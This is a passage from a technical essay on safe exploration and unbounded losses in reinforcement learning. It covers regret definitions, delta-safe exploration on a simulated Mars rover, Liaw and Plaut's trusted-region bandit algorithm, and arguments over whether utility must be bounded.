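It also doesn't apply to agents that give up asymptotic optimality. One of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, though an asymptotically optimal agent would have to. But *AIXI*, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and maximises expected reward, may decide at some point that more exploration is not worth the risk.

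Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, unless it is a dud that never pays. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it is a dud and 1/4 that it pays from the very first step. Trying it once at the start is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than the 0.5 from playing safe, so the agent explores. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability of a dud rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to pay at step 200, the agent will never find out.

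Suppose instead that a failed try leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The first try is then worth only 0.25, so the agent never makes it. But it refuses only because it considers the trap possible, and an agent that gave the trap no probability would make the try and risk being trapped. Giving up asymptotic optimality therefore allows an agent to be cautious but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

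How much the theorem matters depends on whether an agent should have to do well in worlds like the one where the sixth crossing leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues defend the general setting by arguing that the real world is not a small MDP whose states the agent can see and count. That is a good reason to study the general setting, but not to demand near-perfect performance in every computable world. The theorem is best read as an argument against that demand. No practical system comes close to such performance, so the theorem does not predict what any particular machine will do.

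### Success criteria that hide the failure

Asymptotic optimality has a second oddity, which Cohen and colleagues point out themselves. An agent in a trap satisfies it, because the best policy would do just as badly from there. The forgiving definition of regret has the same defect. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* writes it as

regret = sum over steps t of [ V\*(s_t) − V(s_t) ]

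where s_t is the state the learner has reached at step t, V\* is the value of the best policy from that state, and V is the value of the learner's own policy from the same state.

Measured this way, a learner that takes the road to Hell in Heaven or Hell has almost no average regret. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy at the start is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 99 points, and the learner's policy is worth 0, so the first step adds 99 to regret. Every policy is worth 0 from then on, so regret stops growing. After a million steps, average regret is about 0.0001 a step, which looks like excellent learning. Plaut and colleagues instead run the learner and the comparison policy separately from the same starting state. By their definition, the learner's regret after a million steps is 999,999, the maximum possible.

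*Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) also measures regret along the learner's own path. One reason to do so is that if an MDP can contain a Heaven and a Hell, every algorithm has linear worst-case regret when measured from a common start, so the stricter definition doesn't separate good algorithms from bad ones. Regret along the learner's own path does show how quickly it learns to act well in the part of the world it is in, but a low figure is not evidence that things went well.

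A common starting state corrects this, but a total over many steps can hide harm in another way, as with the fleet of robots whose wrecks grew like √T. Theorists call a learner "no-regret" if its regret is sublinear, so that fleet qualifies despite 1,000 wrecks in a million trips. A regret of 1,000 is a very good result if each point is a late parcel, but if each point is a death, the learner has killed 1,000 more people than the best policy would have and still counts as no-regret. The total is also the same for 1,000 deaths as for a million trips that each lost a thousandth of a point.

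Plaut and colleagues ask for subconstant regret for this reason. Their objection applies whenever the harm is permanent for somebody, even if the MDP has no traps and the learner carries on as before.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel restricted where the learner may explore, but kept the aim of exploration the same. The methods they criticised favour whatever the learner has visited least. One of them, R-MAX, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to every transition that is still poorly known. This works if the learner can always return, but otherwise it draws the learner towards places it can't leave. Human beginners are more careful. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of skiers who avoid a slope that ends in a valley with no lift.

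They call an exploration policy *δ-safe* if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy would take it home with probability at least δ. A single return policy has to do this across all the worlds the agent considers possible, so it is not enough for each world to have its own way back. Suppose a rover knows that one of two paths leads out of a valley, but not which one. If the wrong path is a dead end, a rover that enters the valley will later have to choose blindly between Heaven and Hell.

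Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but the algorithm also rejects some δ-safe policies.

They tested it on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater but couldn't get out. The table shows how much each rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map in 15,000 steps.

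| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Among the other three, safety did limit exploration. The rover learned nearly five times as much when it had to keep a 70% chance of return as when it had to keep a 98% chance. These results come from one simulated landscape, but safe exploration also did better than unrestricted exploration in random grid worlds. Even a 98% chance of return leaves considerable risk across many rovers. If 50 rovers each have that chance independently, the probability that all of them could get home is 36%.

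The method works because the rover can measure slopes from a distance. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) observes that Moldovan and Abbeel's method and several later ones all rely on some similarity between situations to learn which actions are dangerous without trying them. In Heaven or Hell there is nothing to measure and no similar action to learn from, so a learner that required a way back could never move.

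Being able to return from a state also doesn't make that state safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulated a rover in the same region of Mars. A version that avoided unsafe ground but ignored the return journey quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked only for a way back, but every state was reachable under its model, so the check ruled nothing out. The full method required both safe ground and a way back, and it explored over 80% of the area it could reach safely.

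Both conditions concern the rover itself. A delivery robot that injures a pedestrian can still drive back to the depot. The injury would count as irreversible only if the robot's designers included the pedestrian's health in their description of the home state, because the robot could not then return to that state.

### Training before deployment

Plaut and colleagues anticipate the obvious objection that engineers usually train a system in a simulator or a laboratory, where they can reverse its mistakes, before deploying it. If they then keep its policy fixed, the deployed system does not explore at all. The theorems about regret and asymptotic optimality, by contrast, describe a learner that starts with little or no knowledge and finds out about the world by acting in it.

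The reply is partly right. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers only agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and training can rule out a great many. They make a similar point by comparing training to raising a child. Until a child can judge which unknown things to leave alone, her parents try to arrange her surroundings so that she might break an arm but not her neck. If a simulator contains both Heaven and Hell, the learner can visit both, and the problem disappears.

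When a system is trained in a simulator, the recoverability assumption holds during training but may still be false after deployment. Training helps with an irreversible choice only if the simulator contained that choice or one similar enough to learn from. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general systems will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, and that models often behave unpredictably in them. Even a fixed policy that does no exploring can cause permanent damage by treating an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one. If the system keeps learning from its own actions after deployment, the theorems about exploration become relevant again.

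How much this matters depends on how many irreversible choices the system faces. Suppose training settles 999 out of every 1,000 of them, and the remaining one is a coin toss between Heaven and Hell. Each choice then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in Hell. A machine that makes ten such choices in its working life has a 0.5% chance of ending up there. The chance rises to 39% for 1,000 choices and 92% for 5,000. The reply is therefore convincing for a narrow machine in surroundings its designers know well, but much weaker for a general system that makes irreversible choices every day in places nobody simulated.

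## What happens when losses have no lower limit?

Even without a trap, a single action can ruin a run if it causes a large enough loss. Liaw and Plaut conclude that a learner can still do well without a mentor when its losses have no limit, provided that it sees its situation before acting, can safely decline to act, and can count on similar situations having similar results.

### Commit or abstain

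At each step, the agent observes an *input* x, a list of n numbers describing its situation, and chooses between two actions. If it *abstains*, it takes a default action that is assumed safe and always gives a reward of 0. If it *commits*, it follows a policy it learned earlier and receives a reward r(x), which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This is a *contextual bandit* because rewards depend on the input, but actions don't affect later inputs.

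The input 0, called the origin, stands for a completely familiar situation. The distance |x| from the origin measures how far out-of-distribution an input is. Liaw and Plaut make two assumptions about r. Committing pays at the origin, so r(0) > 0. The reward is also *Lipschitz*, which means that for some constant L,

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for any two inputs. Together these assumptions imply that committing at distance d loses less than L·d.

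Suppose that every morning the delivery robot receives a number x, whose size |x| measures how far street conditions are from those in its training. It can stay in the depot for a reward of 0, or go out for a reward of r(x) = 1 − |x|, so L = 1. The reward for going out is 1 in familiar conditions, −9 at distance 10 and −999 at distance 1,000. The best policy is to go out only when |x| is below 1. The robot isn't told r, so it can't rule out that r(x) is 1 everywhere.

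In this model, each situation has a finite loss, and losses have no overall limit only because inputs can be arbitrarily unfamiliar. Bubeck and colleagues studied heavy-tailed bandits, where any try of an action can produce an extreme loss. Here the random noise in each reward is subgaussian, so extreme losses almost always occur on inputs far from familiar ones, and that distance serves as a warning.

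Each input is an independent draw from one distribution, which the agent doesn't know. Regret at each step is the reward of the better action for that input minus the reward of the chosen one. Abstaining wrongly adds at most 1 to regret, while committing wrongly can add any amount. But an agent that abstains learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing.

### One careless commit

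Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. The proof uses r(x) = 1 − L·|x|, which satisfies all the assumptions. For the first input x,

regret at step 1 = max(0, 1 − L·|x|) − (1 − L·|x|) ≥ L·|x| − 1

Regret at later steps is never negative, so

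expected regret of the whole run ≥ L · E|x| − 1 = ∞

The argument also covers algorithms that make their first commit with some constant probability, or after abstaining for a constant number of steps. Their common fault is that they explore regardless of how unfamiliar the input is. UCB1 has this fault because it starts by trying every action.

The standard example of inputs with an infinite average distance is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal distribution. In its standard form, half of all draws lie within 1 of the origin, but about 6% lie beyond 10 and one in 1,570 lies beyond 1,000. On average, one draw in 500,000 lies beyond 318,000. For a normal distribution with variance 5, the corresponding distance is less than 11.

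The theorem does not apply to normally distributed inputs, although the reward 1 − |x| has no lower limit for them either. With variance 5, the expected regret of a careless first commit is only 0.96.

### When every input is unfamiliar

Caution can't always help. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the planned number of steps. The argument resembles the one for Heaven or Hell. A coin toss decides between a good world, where committing always gives a reward of 1, and a bad world, where the reward is 1 − L·|x|, or 1 − LT at this distance. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds until it commits.

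- If the agent commits at some point, there is a 1/2 chance that it is in the bad world, where its first commit adds LT − 1 to regret. Its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2.
- If the agent never commits, there is a 1/2 chance that it is in the good world, where it misses 1 point at each of T steps. Its expected regret is at least T/2.

For L = 1 and T = 1,000, these amounts are 499.5 and 500. An agent that chooses at random whether to commit gets a weighted average of the two, which can't be less than the smaller one. Averaged over the coin toss, regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and so it must do so in at least one of the two worlds. (The last line of the published proof has an extra factor, which can be zero, but the weighted average works without it.)

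In this proof, the worst reward in a run of T steps is 1 − LT, so rewards are bounded for any given T. The agent fails because the range of possible rewards grows linearly with T.

The construction also moves the inputs further away as the run gets longer. If the distribution stays fixed, the share of inputs beyond a given distance shrinks towards zero as that distance grows, and Liaw and Plaut's algorithm relies on this.

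### A trusted region

The algorithm takes as inputs the planned number of steps T, the constant L and the noise level σ. It defines a *trusted region*, a ball of radius ln T around the origin, and divides it into *bins*, cubes of side length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). With one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the region runs from −13.8 to 13.8 and contains about 2,760 bins of width 0.01.

For each bin, the agent records the number of commits there, k, and their average reward. It handles each new input as follows:

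1. If the input is outside the trusted region, abstain.
2. If the input is in a bin where average + margin + L·√n·w is below 0, abstain.
3. Otherwise commit, and update the bin's average.

The term L·√n·w is the most that r can vary within a bin, because √n·w is the length of the bin's diagonal. The margin is a version of Hoeffding's margin that allows for both noise and variation within the bin:

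margin = √( (σ² + nL²w²) · ln(2T⁴) / (c·k) )

where c is a constant. For an untried bin the margin is infinite. The sum in the second rule is an upper estimate of what committing could pay anywhere in the bin, so when it falls below zero the agent has *certified* the bin as harmful. It then abstains there for the rest of the run, because it collects no further data that could change the estimate.

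Liaw and Plaut leave c unspecified. With the standard value of 1/2, the margin is about 10.6/√k for the robot with r(x) = 1 − |x|, σ = 1 and a million planned steps. If the averages match the true means, the robot certifies the most harmful bins fastest. It certifies a bin at distance 13 after a single commit, which loses 12 points. At distance 5 it needs 8 commits and loses 32 points, and at distance 2 it needs 115 commits and loses 115 points.

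Inside the trusted region, the algorithm is optimistic, much like UCB1, because it treats each bin as worth trying until the evidence rules it out. The pessimism that Liaw and Plaut recommend is only in the first rule, which stops the agent from ever committing outside the region, even if committing has gone well inside it.

The first rule effectively restores bounded rewards. If an agent commits only within a distance of about ln T, its expected loss in one step is at most about L·ln T, which is 13.8 for the robot. This limit comes from the agent's own restraint, so the designer doesn't have to assume that the environment has one.

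The risk allowed in the trusted region depends on the unit of distance. If engineers rescale their measure so that every input is ten times further from the origin, the region's width and the largest possible loss within it both fall to a tenth. The theorem holds at either scale because it concerns growth with T. But choosing the scale for an actual run is a safety decision, and the theorem is little help in making it.

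### The regret bound

For any fixed distribution of inputs, Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(|x| ≥ ln T)

On their conference poster, Liaw and Plaut call the first part the discretisation error and the second the tail error. Both grow more slowly than T, so regret is sublinear.

The discretisation error comes from commits inside the trusted region, and bin size affects it in two opposite ways. Smaller bins give the agent more places to test, because the number of bins grows like 1/w^n, where w is the bin width. In a bin with average reward −m, the agent needs about 1/m² commits to certify the harm and loses about m on each, for a total of about 1/m. For the bins in this calculation, m is at least about w, so the agent loses at most about 1/w per bin and about 1/w^(n+1) across all of them.

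Larger bins blur the boundary between good and bad inputs. Where the reward for committing is close to zero, the agent may never certify a bin and may keep losing about w per step, or T·w over the run. The two amounts are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)), which gives the exponent (n+1)/(n+2). The logarithms come mainly from the radius of the trusted region.

The proof also has to account for the chance, at most 1/T, that some of the confidence intervals fail. When losses have no limit, even a rare failure could make expected regret infinite. But the agent stays inside the trusted region whatever its estimates are, so its regret over the whole run is at most about T · (1 + L·ln T). Multiplied by the 1/T chance of failure, this adds only about 1 + L·ln T to expected regret.

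The tail error is the reward the agent misses by abstaining outside the trusted region, which is at most 1 point per step. For normal inputs with variance 5, it is less than a thousandth of a point over a million steps. For standard Cauchy inputs, about 4.6% of inputs fall outside the region, so the agent can miss 46,000 points over the same number of steps. This share shrinks very slowly as the run gets longer. It is still 2.3% in a run of a trillion steps, and it drops below 1% only in runs of more than 10^27 steps.

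Liaw and Plaut suggest a larger radius, T^a for some small a, if the designer knows that the tails shrink like a power of the distance, as the Cauchy distribution's do. This improves the growth rate of the tail error, but the benefit can take a very long time to appear. With a = 0.1, T^a exceeds ln T only after about 3 × 10^15 steps.

### Simulations

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on synthetic one-dimensional inputs, with up to 500,000 steps and normal noise of variance 1. They drew inputs from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a standard Cauchy distribution, and they used two reward functions. The old policy works everywhere under r(x) = 1, but only near the origin under r(x) = 1 − |x|.

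They compared their algorithm with an agent that always commits, one that always abstains, and *Lipschitz UCB1*, a standard method that divides the inputs into bins and runs UCB1 in each bin. They ran every algorithm with 10 different random seeds.

| Reward for committing | Normal inputs | Cauchy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | Both learning algorithms do well | Both learning algorithms do well |
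| 1 − \|x\| | Both learning algorithms do well | The cautious algorithm does well; Lipschitz UCB1 has very high regret |

Rewards have no floor in either case in the bottom row, yet Lipschitz UCB1 fails only with Cauchy inputs, so the missing floor alone doesn't explain the failure. How often extreme inputs occur also matters. Among 500,000 normal inputs, the most distant is usually around 11, and a mistaken commit there loses about 10 points. A distant Cauchy input almost always falls in a bin that Lipschitz UCB1 has never tried, so it commits, regardless of what it has learned about nearer bins. The worst of these commits usually loses more than the roughly 140,000 points an agent would miss by abstaining for the entire run.

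The cautious algorithm forgoes some reward by abstaining when committing would be safe. When committing earns 1 on every input and inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, about 4.8% of inputs lie outside the trusted region at T = 500,000. The algorithm abstains on these and forgoes about 24,000 points, while always abstaining would forgo all 500,000.

Liaw and Plaut also tracked the agent's behaviour during the longest runs with r(x) = 1 − |x|. The number of bins it had certified as harmful rose quickly and then levelled off, and its rate of abstention also settled.

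The researchers describe these simulations as basic and say rigorous testing was beyond the scope of the paper. They didn't include another risk-sensitive algorithm because they found none that allowed a fair comparison. The synthetic data also satisfy every assumption of the theorem, so the results show how the algorithm works under those assumptions but are not evidence that they hold for a real robot.

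### Does expected regret measure the stakes?

The infinite regret in the first theorem depends on losses so rare that almost no run would contain them. To see how much, keep the Cauchy inputs and L = 1 but put a floor under the reward, so that committing never pays less than −M. The expected value of a quantity that is never negative is the area under the curve of its exceedance probabilities. The regret of a first commit exceeds u when |x| exceeds 1 + u, as long as u is below M, and it can't exceed M. For a standard Cauchy input, the chance that |x| exceeds s is (2/π)·arctan(1/s), or about 2/(πs) when s is large. Therefore

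expected regret = ∫ from 1 to M+1 of (2/π)·arctan(1/s) ds

≈ (2/π) · (ln M − 0.13)

With M = 1,000,000, this is 0.637 × (13.82 − 0.13), so a floor at minus one million reduces the expected regret of the first commit from infinity to about 8.7.

Expected regret grows with the logarithm of the floor's magnitude because losses ten times larger are about ten times rarer, so each power of ten contributes the same amount. Making the floor a thousand times lower adds only 4.4 to the expected regret. Even with a floor at −10^100, the expected regret is about 147.

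The figure of 8.7 is hard to confirm by experiment. About half of it comes from the part of losses that exceeds 1,000, and losses that large occur only about once in 1,570 tries, so someone who repeated the first commit 1,000 times would usually get an average well below 8.7.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015) study the general problem in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. When a heavy-tailed quantity has a very remote bound, its mean is finite, but data from well inside the bound look almost exactly like data from a distribution with an infinite mean. An analyst who relies on the data alone may therefore wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. Ordinary experience with small losses would not show whether real losses have such a bound.

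Risk managers often use other measures. *Value-at-risk* at 99% is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed, and *expected shortfall* is the average loss in those worst cases. Here they are for the first commit with different floors.

| Floor on the reward | Expected regret | Value-at-risk (99%) | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 4.3 | 63 | 238 |
| −1,000,000 | 8.7 | 63 | 678 |
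| −1,000,000,000 | 13.1 | 63 | 1,118 |
| None | Infinite | 63 | Infinite |

Neither value-at-risk nor expected shortfall solves the problem. The first stays the same however bad the worst 1% of cases become, and the second is infinite whenever expected regret is.

If "high stakes" means that one mistake can ruin a whole run, the chance of losing more than T points in one step is a more direct measure than expected regret, because a run of T steps can earn at most T points, 1 per step. For an agent that makes one careless commit with Cauchy inputs, that chance is about 2/(πT), or one in 1.6 million for a run of a million steps. An agent that commits at every step takes this risk T times, so its chance of at least one such loss is about 47%, however long the run. Expected regret is infinite for both agents, so it does not distinguish between them.

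By this measure, the first theorem overstates the danger of one careless commit, but the simulations suggest that repeated careless commits are a real danger. A floor at −1,000,000 would not have prevented Lipschitz UCB1 from failing. In roughly three-quarters of its longest runs with Cauchy inputs, no input would have been distant enough for the loss to reach the floor.

Expected regret can also make an algorithm look safer than it is. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms whose expected regret in ordinary bandits grows as slowly as possible, in proportion to ln T over T steps. It proves that, for most continuous reward distributions, the chance of such an algorithm's regret exceeding x is roughly 1/x, up to values of x proportional to T. In a run of a million steps, the chance of regret near a million is very roughly one in a million.

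This usually happens when the best action gives low rewards on its first few tries and the algorithm then mostly avoids it. These runs barely affect the mean regret, but they raise the average squared regret, which grows at least about as fast as T.

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. With 1 + b times as much exploration, the chance of regret above x falls to roughly x^(−(1+b)). That works when each trial can do little harm, as in the bandits they study. In Liaw and Plaut's model, extra exploration of distant inputs would be the main danger.

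The infinite-mean model is still a useful warning. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) point out that many results and intuitions from finite-mean models fail or reverse when the mean is infinite. For example, averaging usually reduces risk, but the average of 1,000 independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw. Chen and Wang advise great caution with classic methods whenever an infinite mean can't be ruled out. The first theorem supports that advice for learning algorithms. Infinite expected regret is a good reason to distrust a guarantee based on averages, but we can infer little from it about how likely a disaster is.

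### How long before the guarantee helps?

An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so a bound above T promises less than doing nothing would. At a million steps with n = 1, the discretisation error is

T^(2/3) · (ln T)² = 10,000 × 191 = 1.9 million

if we ignore constants and set L + σ² to 1. The table shows what happens with more dimensions, on the same basis.

| Dimensions of the input (n) | Growth of the bound | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Steps until the bound falls below T |
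|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.67 · (ln T)² | 1.9 million | 24 million |
| 2 | T^0.75 · (ln T)³ | 83 million | About 10^20 |
| 3 | T^0.80 · (ln T)⁴ | 2.3 billion | About 10^39 |
| 10 | T^0.92 · (ln T)¹¹ | About 10^18 | About 10^390 |

Including the constants makes the bound much weaker. For n = 1, L = 1, σ = 1 and c = 1/2, the explicit formula in the proof bounds regret at about a billion after a million steps. The algorithm's actual regret can be far lower, as the simulations show, but the theorem does not guarantee this for runs of that length.

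More dimensions also mean more bins to learn about. In a run of a million steps, the trusted region contains about 600,000 bins in two dimensions and 44 million in three, so in three dimensions the agent would see at most one bin in 44. As n grows, the exponent (n+1)/(n+2) approaches 1, and the guarantee approaches the regret of an agent that learns nothing.

Most of this weakness would remain if losses were bounded, because smoothness alone gives a learner very little information about a space with many dimensions. Slivkins derives the same exponent for ordinary Lipschitz bandits with average rewards between 0 and 1, where the learner relies on similarity between actions instead of inputs. He also proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve the exponent in general.

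Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the bound is most meaningful when n is small, and they suggest several ways to improve it. Their algorithm learns about each bin separately, but a commit also gives some information about neighbouring bins, so the algorithm could reasonably extend the trusted region around a bin that has proved safe. Some high-dimensional inputs also vary in only a few important ways, and a learner that found those could ignore the rest.

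### What smoothness rules out

Liaw and Plaut write that earlier work on agents with a safe fallback action generally assumes that no single step can violate the safety constraint by more than a fixed amount. They replace that limit with the Lipschitz condition, which restricts how fast rewards can fall as the input changes.

This is a natural assumption for a robot that gets slower as snow gets deeper, but some harms have sharp thresholds. Suppose two street scenes are 0.01 apart in the robot's measure of distance. In one, the robot passes a pedestrian safely, and in the other it hits her and loses a million points. L must be at least 100 million. The theorem still applies, but the trusted region allows losses of up to about 1.4 billion points in a single step when T is a million. If the reward jumps like this between scenes that are arbitrarily close together, no finite L is large enough.

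The algorithm uses L only to set its small allowance for variation within a bin. The radius of the trusted region does not depend on L, so the agent does not become more careful when rewards can fall faster. A designer who doesn't know L can run the algorithm with a guess, but can't say how large a loss the agent risks.

The guarantee also requires that inputs keep coming from the same distribution. In practice they may drift, or one bad day may make another more likely. Liaw and Plaut list this as a limitation, along with the need to know L and σ² in advance. The need to know T is easier to remove, because the agent can restart the algorithm with a doubled horizon whenever the old one ends.

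### Larger risks in longer runs

Liaw and Plaut concede that errors in this model are irreparable only for a fixed run length T. The algorithm therefore takes larger risks in longer runs. The trusted region has a radius of 6.9 for a run of 1,000 steps and 13.8 for a run of a million. If the delivery robot faces conditions at distance 10, it stays in the depot when its owner has planned 1,000 trips. When the owner has planned a million, it goes out unless it has already certified that bin as harmful. The expected loss from going out is 9 points in both cases.

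This is sensible if the points represent money that the company can earn back over the extra trips. But if the points represent injuries to pedestrians, a longer delivery schedule doesn't make it any more reasonable for the robot to go out.

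## Can any real loss be unbounded?

In Liaw and Plaut's model, the reward for committing can fall without limit. An obvious objection is that real losses are limited, because a robot can do only so much damage. Decision theorists have argued for three centuries about the more general question of whether *utility* must have a ceiling, a floor or both. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the purposes of a decision. Under expected utility theory, an agent should average the utilities of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and choose the option with the highest average.

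### The St. Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if that happens on flip n. The expected prize is

(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

An agent that maximises expected money should therefore pay any price to play once, even though it has a 3/4 chance of winning at most 4 dollars. The earlier example, in which losses double as their probability halves, is the same game from the bank's side.

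*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Gabriel Cramér's 1728 suggestion that a sensible person has no more use for 20 million coins than for 10 million, which puts a ceiling on utility. If no prize is worth more than 2^m, the first m flips contribute 1 each and all later flips together contribute 2^m × 1/2^m = 1, so the game is worth m + 1. With a ceiling of 2^40 dollars, about a trillion, the game is worth 41 dollars.

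Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that utility grows like the logarithm of wealth. If we ignore the player's other wealth, the expected utility is then

ln 2 · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2 · ln 2 = ln 4

so the game is worth only 4 dollars. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize. Prizes of 10^2, 10^4, 10^8 and 10^16 dollars then have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each again contributes 1. The same construction works for any utility function without a ceiling, because there is always some prize with a utility of at least 2^n. Only a ceiling rules out all such games, and only a floor rules out the corresponding games with losses.

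Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game because anyone who offers it is lying about how much money they can pay out. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that if the agent gives the offer even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being genuine, the expected utility of accepting is still infinite, since any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

### Which axioms require a bound?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility theory, in their usual form, concern preferences among gambles with finitely many outcomes. One axiom, continuity, requires that if an agent prefers C to B and B to A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An infinitely good C would violate this, because any chance of C would be better than B.

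The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that utility must be bounded, but the argument shows only that no single outcome can have infinite utility. Suppose utility is the number of lives saved, which has no ceiling. Let A save one life, B two lives and C a million. A gamble that gives C with probability 1/999,999 and A otherwise has an expected utility of exactly 2, the same as B. A suitable probability exists for any three finite numbers, so this utility function satisfies continuity.

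Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and Peter Fishburn later proved that they do require bounded utility. The important addition is an axiom called P7, which says roughly that an option worse than every outcome a gamble could produce can't be better than the gamble, and an option better than every outcome can't be worse than the gamble.

A simplified version of the argument starts from the assumption that utility has no ceiling. Then there is a St. Petersburg gamble that gives a utility of 2^k with probability 1/2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theory has to assign this gamble a finite utility. But each outcome contributes 1, so the first n outcomes contribute n, and the rest can only add to that. The gamble's utility is therefore at least n for every n, which is impossible for a finite number. The same argument with losses shows that utility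 must have a floor.

Other axioms avoid this result. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that allow infinitely many outcomes and unbounded utility, as long as every gamble under consideration has finite expected utility. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) uses a condition called truncation-continuity to allow any distribution with a finite mean, including the normal distribution. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* drops the requirement that the agent can rank every pair of options.

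*Utility need not be bounded* argues that the bound is an artefact of how the standard axioms handle infinite games. That seems right. If utility equals reward, Savage's axioms exclude even Gaussian rewards, which a bandit algorithm can handle without difficulty. The theorem shows that an agent with unbounded utility can't consistently rank every conceivable gamble, but it has no bearing on how large real losses can be.

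### A finite world with an unknown limit

The physical argument for a bound is simpler. A delivery robot acts on a planet with finitely many people, each of whom has a finite life. If events can turn out in only finitely many distinguishable ways, the utility of the worst outcome is a lower bound. This holds however highly the designer values a life.

A designer can be certain that losses have a limit without knowing what it is. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to a worst possible loss of 2, 1/4 to a worst loss of 4, 1/8 to 8, and so on. The loss is bounded under each hypothesis, but the expected worst loss is infinite. To rule this out with a bound, she would need to know a single limit that holds under every hypothesis.

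The world may not be finite. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that current knowledge of cosmology leaves infinite payoffs possible. An engineer programming a delivery robot can reasonably ignore this, but it is harder to ignore for an agent that is supposed to consider every possibility, such as AIXI.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, studies agents of this kind. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, which must not shrink faster than some computable function allows. For example, the environment described by the i-th program could get a probability proportional to 2^(−i). Utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc proves three results for computable utility functions:

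- If utility has no ceiling, the expected utility of every policy is +∞ or undefined.
- If utility has no floor, the expected utility of every policy is −∞ or undefined.
- If it has neither, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof uses an extremely fast-growing function F, where F(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops. F exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc uses the programs behind F to construct environments that fit everything the agent has seen so far and then produce utilities as large as F(n). Their probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, so probability times utility is at least 1 for infinitely many of them, and the sum that defines expected utility does not converge. These environments don't depend on the agent's actions, so the result covers even a policy of doing nothing.

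De Blanc says the simplest remedy is to bound utility. Alternatives include considering fewer environments, using an uncomputable utility function, or basing utility on something other than perceptions. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Standard AIXI avoids the problem because its total discounted reward is bounded.

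However, a bound doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that utility must also be continuous in a suitable sense. Suppose pressing a button at step t has a utility of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it has a utility of 0. Every utility is between 0 and 1, but waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best time to press.

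*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly concludes that, in a population of programs, expected utility converges when fitness does if average utility is a bounded and continuous function of a program's fitness. Without a bound, even a small chance of one catastrophic program can send expected utility to −∞. For example, if the chance at generation k falls like 1/k while the harm grows like k², the expected harm grows like k.

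These are good reasons to bound the utility of an agent that treats every computable world as possible. No practical system does this, so the reasons apply less to a robot that considers a limited range of street conditions.

### What a floor does to an agent

A floor on utility has its own cost, because an agent near the floor has little left to lose. Suppose an agent's utility after x deaths is

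u(x) = −x / (x + 1,000)

which never falls below −1.

| Deaths | Utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.0099 |
| 1,000 | −0.5 |
| 99,000 | −0.99 |
| 999,000 | −0.999 |

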